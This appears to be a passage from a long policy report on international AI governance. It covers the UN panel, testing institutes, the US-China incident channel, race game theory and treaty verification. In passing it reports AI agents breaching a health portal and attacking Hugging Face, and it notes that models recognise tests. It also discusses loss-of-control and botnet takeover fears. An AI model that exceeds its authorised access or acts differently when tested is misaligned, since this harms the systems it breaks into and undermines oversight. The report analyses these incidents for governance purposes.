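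Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test on patients. If AI cut the discovery to a day, the drug would still take eight years, only a third less than before. To get much more benefit from better AI, a country would have to find a faster way to test drugs safely. Kapoor and colleagues complain that technological optimists ignore such bottlenecks, while defenders of the status quo identify them but don't try to remove them. They want institutions to reform, and they criticise the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

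Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that large economic and social effects would take decades, because inventing a method, building products from it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. Danish workers' wages and hours had barely changed, which fits this view.

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences centred on resilience. RAND (2026), which defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, also recommends making it the main goal of AI policy. A waterworks can become more resilient by installing a float switch, regularly practising running the pumps by hand, and arranging to borrow tankers. These measures help whether the cause of a failure is a bad forecast, a hacker or a storm, so the waterworks can justify them without predicting AI's abilities. They would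 have been just as useful in the outages of November 2026, which investigators did not trace to AI.

Anticipatory governance, which means preparing for several possible futures before knowing which will occur, has much in common with capability-based planning. Neither depends on one forecast, and both would recommend many of the same precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which is a reason for incident reporting and independent tests. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the AI agents produced.

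Researchers disagree about restricting a technology before it does harm. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when everyone has one. *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Supporters of capability thresholds can answer that the safeguards cost little until a model crosses a threshold. But the testing and audits cost money from the start, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

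The argument about bottlenecks is strongest for benefits, which usually require a hospital, a court or an employer to change how it works. Harm often doesn't require such cooperation, and the intruder near Monterrey did not need a utility to approve a new procedure. AI companies also face fewer outside obstacles when they use AI in their own research, and METR found that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. Regulators and cautious customers will not slow this work down, but chip shortages and the difficulty of judging research still may.

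Slow institutions can also delay safeguards more than they delay adoption. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outrunning the ability to protect against the risks. It proposes a resilience agenda, the remedy that Kapoor and colleagues also prefer. But if it is right, operators are installing AI before their organisations are ready, and it would be unwise to rely on slow institutions to hold back adoption.

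Resilience is also hard to write into law while people use the word to mean different things. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports the views of more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. To a backup team it means restoring a system after an agent wrongly deletes something, and to an infrastructure team, being able to switch models when one goes down or becomes too expensive. A legislator would have to be more specific, for example by requiring every large water utility to run for 72 hours without AI once a year and publish the result.

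People can recover from some harms, but by definition not from a permanent loss of control over AI. The World Internet Conference makes this distinction when it advises responding quickly to frequent harms, monitoring those that build up slowly, and testing for dangerous abilities before release where the damage could be irreversible. On that division, most of the budget for infrastructure failures and slow social damage should go to resilience. Capability thresholds are justified for irreversible harms, even if Kapoor and colleagues are right that most of AI's effects will arrive slowly.

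## What international bodies and agreements do now

A government can enforce a capability threshold only on developers it can regulate. In 2026 Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Australian officials could repair the portal, but OpenAI, an American company, had decided how to test the agent and what to let it do. The incident is a small example of Sinha's point that countries cannot contain AI risks alone.

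Governments have set up international arrangements to summarise the science, discuss policy, test models, make law, and keep rivals in contact during a crisis. Outside the European Union, no international body can order a company to stop training or selling a model.

### Shared science

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 experts to three-year terms. They come from all of the UN's regional groups and serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

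The panel summarises existing research in an annual report and can issue shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It may inform policy but not prescribe it. For example, it can report that developers have almost no way to prevent the misuse of open-weight models, but it can't recommend that governments ban such models. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is not bound by this restriction and told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the preliminary report, according to UN News (2026).

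The United Nations panel has no power to test models or demand documents. Its members point out that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel gives governments a better summary of public evidence, but no new information about the models that companies keep private.

The panel wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does similar work on the climate, takes six to seven years for each round of reports. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes this comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A panel on AI could not work as slowly as the IPCC. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6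 months, as METR estimates, it will grow about sevenfold between July 2026 and the panel's next report in May 2027. But by working faster, the AI panel gives up most of the time that the IPCC has for thorough review of its drafts.

Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have a way to guide it, and richer countries opposed this. Both sides wanted to protect it from technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Those four are too few to outvote the other 36, and they probably know more about the newest models than most academics do.

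Oweke also worries that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. An assembly of all the IPCC's member states decides its rules on matters such as conflicts of interest. The AI panel has no such assembly, and Guterres told its members at their first meeting that they would establish their own working methods, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. This protects the scientists from governments, but also makes it easier for a government that dislikes a finding to say it never agreed to the process.

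Resolution 79/325 also restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI. Its mandate covers a criminal gang's use of an AI model to attack a power grid, but probably not an army's use of the same model. This excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of AI-assisted biological weapons, both possible sources of very large harm. The panel plans briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. So far it has not named loss of control as a subject, although the preliminary report covers it and more subjects can be added.

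The *International AI Safety Report* is older and narrower than the UN panel. Thirty countries agreed to support it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in early 2025 and early 2026. Governments and companies can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The division of work between the report and the panel is fairly sensible, but the report lacks a mandate from the whole UN and depends more on one government's goodwill because Britain pays for it.

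The two reports are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report as a source. When both warn that models can recognise tests, a minister should treat the warnings as two summaries of the same evidence.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where all UN members can discuss AI policy. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel released its report five days before the meeting, which left delegations little time to study it.

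The attendance was itself an achievement. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Even if every other UN member went to Geneva, more than 80 of those 118 must have gone too. But a meeting of that size has little time for bargaining. A five-minute speech from each delegation would have taken up more than 13 hours of the two days.

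The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It records areas of agreement but is not binding. The main themes were unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that child protection stood out. This is unsurprising, since the harm is visible and no government wants to defend it. The article also describes the basic difficulty with including every country: it makes the process legitimate but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all of them will accept.

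Governments put capacity-building ahead of safety, which is the top priority for most other groups. Capacity here means the computers, data and trained people a country needs to build AI or control how others' AI is used. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress to back up existing promises.

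Building capacity is also a way to reduce near-term risks in countries whose languages have little digital text. The UN panel reports that machine translation has turned the Tigrinya for "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and a hospital there needs people who can test a translation tool before doctors rely on it. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in such languages than in English.

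Building capacity does much less to address long-term risks. A new data centre would help Ethiopia run its own models, but it would not reveal whether a model trained in California or Hangzhou had a hidden ability. A small country with excellent testers might still not get access to an unreleased model.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on the most important subjects, which is more than the first Dialogue's co-chairs were required to do. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the Dialogue, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

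### The network of testing institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare their methods. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which like the United States builds many of the leading models, was not a founding member.

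Institutes in different countries can get stronger evidence about a model by combining their test results. If ten institutes each test a model 300 times without a failure, combining their results lowers the upper limit on its failure rate from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The institutes need common methods to do this, because they have to test the same version of the model and agree on what counts as a failure. Combining results does not help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

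The network has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls it one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and wants to link it with the UN panel. Each would make up for the other's weakness, since the panel cannot test models and the network represents few countries.

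Some members have dropped the word "safety" as well. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. In May 2026 the American standards agency also renamed the institute's consortium of more than 280 organisations and gave it the added task of promoting American AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Despite the new names, the American centre still evaluates frontier models and the consortium has a group on chemical and biological security, but an agency that promotes its country's products has a reason not to publicise their faults.

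The network cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Each institute has only the powers its own government gives it, and otherwise relies on developers to cooperate. The UN panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds a country only after that country ratifies it. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify it before it can take effect.

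A country that joins must protect human rights throughout the use of AI systems, assess the systems' risks, and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. These duties suit cases such as a welfare algorithm that wrongly refuses benefits, because the family could contest the refusal and the agency would have to keep the records needed to do so. Countries must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

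The treaty's exclusions limit what it does about long-term risks. It does not cover national defence, lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and generally excludes research on unreleased systems. It could therefore miss an advanced model used only inside a company's laboratory, where a dangerous ability would probably appear first. The research exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, so a test that affected a hospital's computers might be covered.

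Governments can also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take other measures towards the same ends. A conference of the member countries reviews their progress, but no international court or inspectorate enforces the treaty. It could improve the law in countries that already want to regulate AI, but would put little pressure on those that do not.

### The US-China incident channel

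The United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an agreement between them could matter more than one among 100 other countries. On 20 September 2026, at talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators did not discuss American export controls on chips. That probably made agreement easier, but it left the two countries' main dispute over AI unresolved.

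Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Readers who know the term in its usual, narrower sense could easily think the channel is about a technology that may not exist yet, when it is for ordinary AI incidents.

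Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government explained how the channel would work. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nearly two months later, public statements still included no information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

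Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had crossed the border, while Chan's might not have.

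Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese port's computers on a Monday morning, the new Illinois law would usually give the company 72 hours to report it to state officials. They would have to pass the report to Washington, where somebody would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. By then it could be Thursday, and the port's own engineers would have known about the intrusion for days and might have concluded that it was a deliberate American attack.

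The channel would still be useful in that case, because the American government could explain what had happened and the Chinese government could ask questions. This could keep a misunderstanding from leading to retaliation. But a telephone line can't stop the agent, and it doesn't help countries outside the arrangement, such as Australia.

The US-China dialogue on AI may be fragile because it is part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry described the Manhattan discussion as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful at times of tension if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council,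 thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

### The November talks and military decisions

According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent wanted to use the next round, in Shenzhen in November, to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and establish the direct channel. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. News reports of the meeting do not mention an agreed threshold for alerts or a team to handle them.

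The next day, Bessent emphasised to the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the agreement at one point as requiring people to take part in "any military decisions", and at another as requiring that no "major military operation" start without a person.

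The two versions differ greatly. Suppose a general orders an attack and 500 drones then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the second version because a person was involved in launching it, but it violates the first if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Neither version defines "involved", and an officer who has two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved only in a formal sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

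No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and the public account of it comes from Bessent. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (Anews, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did put another commitment in writing at the same summit, a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had also affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons but is less definite. It may help officers on both sides who already want to keep people in charge, but nobody could show that either government had broken it.

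Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That would be an early opportunity to put the understanding in writing and define what would trigger use of the channel.

### What governments want

The US government accepts cooperation with its rival China on particular dangers but rejects worldwide rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military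 Action, Bessent Says*. This is compatible with his opposition to globalist regulation if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

China argues for more international cooperation. In summer 2026 Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals would serve China's interests as well as safety. China is behind in advanced chips, so it has more to gain from international rules that limit the leader, and the partnerships give Chinese companies customers. But American officials also have a commercial reason to reject such rules, so self-interest doesn't show which side is right about the risk.

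Neither government wants safety cooperation to slow its own progress. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This is the competitive pressure that Sinha predicted, and it limits what the two countries can agree on. They agreed on the incident channel because it requires neither to give up computing power.

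Most countries build no frontier models and have little influence over those that do. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. At the summit in Shenzhen, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" for international frameworks. The EU can make foreign companies follow its rules because they want to sell to its 450 million people, but Kenya or Uruguay would find this much harder alone.

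These countries could pool their resources. The UN panel suggests that coalitions may be needed to afford the data, computers, energy and talent for developing AI, and mentions a Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed. The countries could also buy AI together and require the same safety tests for access to their markets. That would give developers a reason to cooperate even if the United States blocked a worldwide agreement, although a company could decline to sell to a small group of countries.

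Existing arrangements overlap in places and leave gaps. The UN panel calls the summits, standards bodies and other venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Countries have done the most to share knowledge, which requires no government to give anything up, and the least to limit what companies and armies may do. Below, a job counts as done only if the arrangement for it already works.

| Job | Main arrangement | Risks for which it is done |
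|---|---|---|
| Summarising the science | UN panel and *International AI Safety Report* | Both |
| Discussing policy among all countries | Global Dialogue | Mainly near-term |
| Testing advanced models | Network of national institutes | Both in part, with little power over developers |
| Protecting people's rights by treaty | Council of Europe convention | Near-term, in countries bound by it |
| Warning a rival about an incident | US-China channel | Neither yet, though it could serve both |
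| Keeping people in charge of military decisions | Unwritten US-China understanding | Neither |
| Limiting dangerous development worldwide | None | Neither |
| Checking that countries keep such limits | None | Neither |

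## What a global arrangement for both kinds of risk would need

The United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents partly because warnings don't slow either of them down. An agreement that slowed them down would be much harder to reach. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain why.

### A game for two countries

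Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. Each cell below lists the first country's result, then the second's. Higher numbers are better.

| | Second country is careful | Second country is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First country is careful | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| First country is fast | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If the second country is careful, the first gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the second goes fast, the first gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Each country does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by going fast.

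A country that chooses speed against a careful rival gets 4 only if it can enjoy winning alone, but an AI system that nobody can control would endanger the winner too. If this shared danger cuts the payoff to 2, a country with a careful rival gets 3 from care and only 2 from speed, so mutual care is stable. Mutual speed is also stable, because against a fast rival care still earns nothing and speed earns 1. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma. If a country thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 3p from care and 2p + (1 − p) from speed, so care is better when p is above one half. Governments in this position need evidence about each other more than they need punishments. One government could promise to be careful if the other is.

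If the prize stays at 4, the countries need penalties. Cheating on a careful partner gains 1, so it stops paying when:

chance of detection × penalty > 1

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 2 to deter cheating. With a 10% chance, it must be more than 10, which is larger than anything else at stake in the game. The simplest penalty is for the partner to go fast too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3 to 1. This loss of 2 deters cheating only if detection is more likely than not. *To regulate or not* (2019) models both detection and a player who starts safely and then copies the rival's last move. Copying may come too late, because an unsafe player might win the whole race before anyone can respond.

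Governments do not know which of these games they are playing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) say the answer depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none.

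A simplified model shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a catastrophe −C. If two equal countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so each expects 0.5. A country that races alone is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner shares enough of the benefits to make losing worth 0.3, that threshold drops to about 1.3, so sharing the benefits of AI is one way to make restraint easier.

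In the full model, unlike the simple game, a leading country that fears catastrophe can pause while the one behind sees its chance and races. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

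### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

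Suppose none of n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two balance:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

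| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so do more teams. Knowing each other's progress also raises the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Governments could therefore share information about accidents and safety methods freely, but should be more careful about telling each other who is ahead. The model's percentages mean little, since it assumes a single winner, a single disaster and no inspectors.

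### Is there a race to the bottom?

China regulates AI, which makes it a poor example for Sinha's warning in The Hindu that if "a country such as China" did not, others would loosen their own rules in a race to the bottom. Mondaq's legal review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that since September 2025, China's online services have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Most Chinese network operators must report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, while Illinois will usually allow 72 hours for AI incidents. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has since intensified.

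China's rules now also cover some longer-term risks. In May 2026 three government agencies named "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China's safety framework includes the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

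But China's May policy also promotes AI agents, setting a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Some of the rules protect the government more than the public. For example, Chinese guidance on AI emergencies covers serious violations of "core socialist values".

There is stronger evidence of a race where a rule would slow development itself. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that lawmakers in both countries appear to have retreated from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Homeland Security News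 Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Governments have therefore been willing to regulate what AI products do, sometimes strictly, but not how fast developers improve them. Sinha correctly identified the pressure but was wrong to expect it to weaken every kind of rule.

### Amodei's call to slow down

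In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Security experts have questioned this, according to IBTimes UK, because the internet is fragmented and such a botnet would need large resources.

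Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work permanently inside each leading company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

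Training would continue under this plan, but companies would spend more time making each model safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Sinha's column in The New Indian Express, reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, and that Trump soon called fear of AI a "hoax". The column, written three years after the article in The Hindu, points out that the endorsements named no rate of progress and required no sacrifice. The two-country game would predict such endorsements from a company that wants to go fast. An honest company in a trust dilemma would also give them, so the endorsements do not show which kind of company each one is.

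The plan is less attractive to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Sinha sees the proposal as a case where the leader pauses while the country behind races, and argues that greater fear of catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, will make a country in second place stop. Export controls could still help if they left China no chance of catching up, but they would also give it less reason to cooperate.

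Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sinha replies that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, while these evaluators depend on the company that invites them and can redact their findings. A law could fix this by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

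*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which followed in November, proposes laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of progress. It rejects stopping development as infeasible and undesirable. It also describes a "race to the top", in which new recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, and the rivals then adopt it. This process could spread practices that are easy to copy, but it did not preserve the promise to pause, which would have been hard to keep.

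### What older treaties teach

Sinha named the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for governing AI, but did not explain how they work.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. For years they concentrated on declared material, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but each country decides whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three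 years later. Inspectors under an AI agreement would similarly have to look for undeclared computers, and its members would have to decide in advance what happens when one of them leaves.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for AI because ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so it covers newly invented poisons from the start. It also lists particular chemicals for closer control, and inspectors visit private factories under rules that protect trade secrets. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a site in another member country, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and invite one in return. Inspection rights in an AI agreement would be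 more useful if members could exercise them without a diplomatic crisis.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best model for keeping up with change. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, and otherwise need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The new limit binds every member about six months after formal notice, without each parliament having to ratify it. The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 the members had agreed that developed countries would stop almost entirely by 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that countries must ratify. The protocol also restricts trade with non-members and has a fund that pays poorer countries'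 costs, so joining is worthwhile even for a government that cares little about ozone.

Sinha's later column adds a lesson from the Cold War, when negotiators limited what they could see. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The American-Soviet agreements on missiles limited launchers that satellites could count.

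AI is harder to monitor than any of these. A government cannot copy enriched uranium, but a trillion-parameter model might fit in a one-terabyte file, which a fast office connection could send abroad in a little over two hours. The same model can write a safety manual or plan an attack, so inspectors learn little from finding that somebody owns it. Private companies build the leading models and hold most of the knowledge needed to inspect them. The technology also changes faster than the treaties' procedures. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls 64-fold during the four years that can pass between the Montreal Protocol's scientific assessments.

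### What inspectors could check

Ideally, an agreement would ban dangerous AI directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this is impossible for now because people don't understand the dangers well enough to write such a ban. It proposes checking for large training runs instead.

Large training runs need many specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million to their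 owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Large data centres are easier for inspectors to find than small ones. One with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about ten megawatts, and its large cooling equipment is easy to spot from space. One with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their finding deserves weight because it is inconvenient for them, as they work for a group that campaigns on existential risk.

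Treaty proposals that set a ceiling on training put it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret run would take roughly this long to reach the limit:

| Limit | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
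| 10²⁷ operations | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

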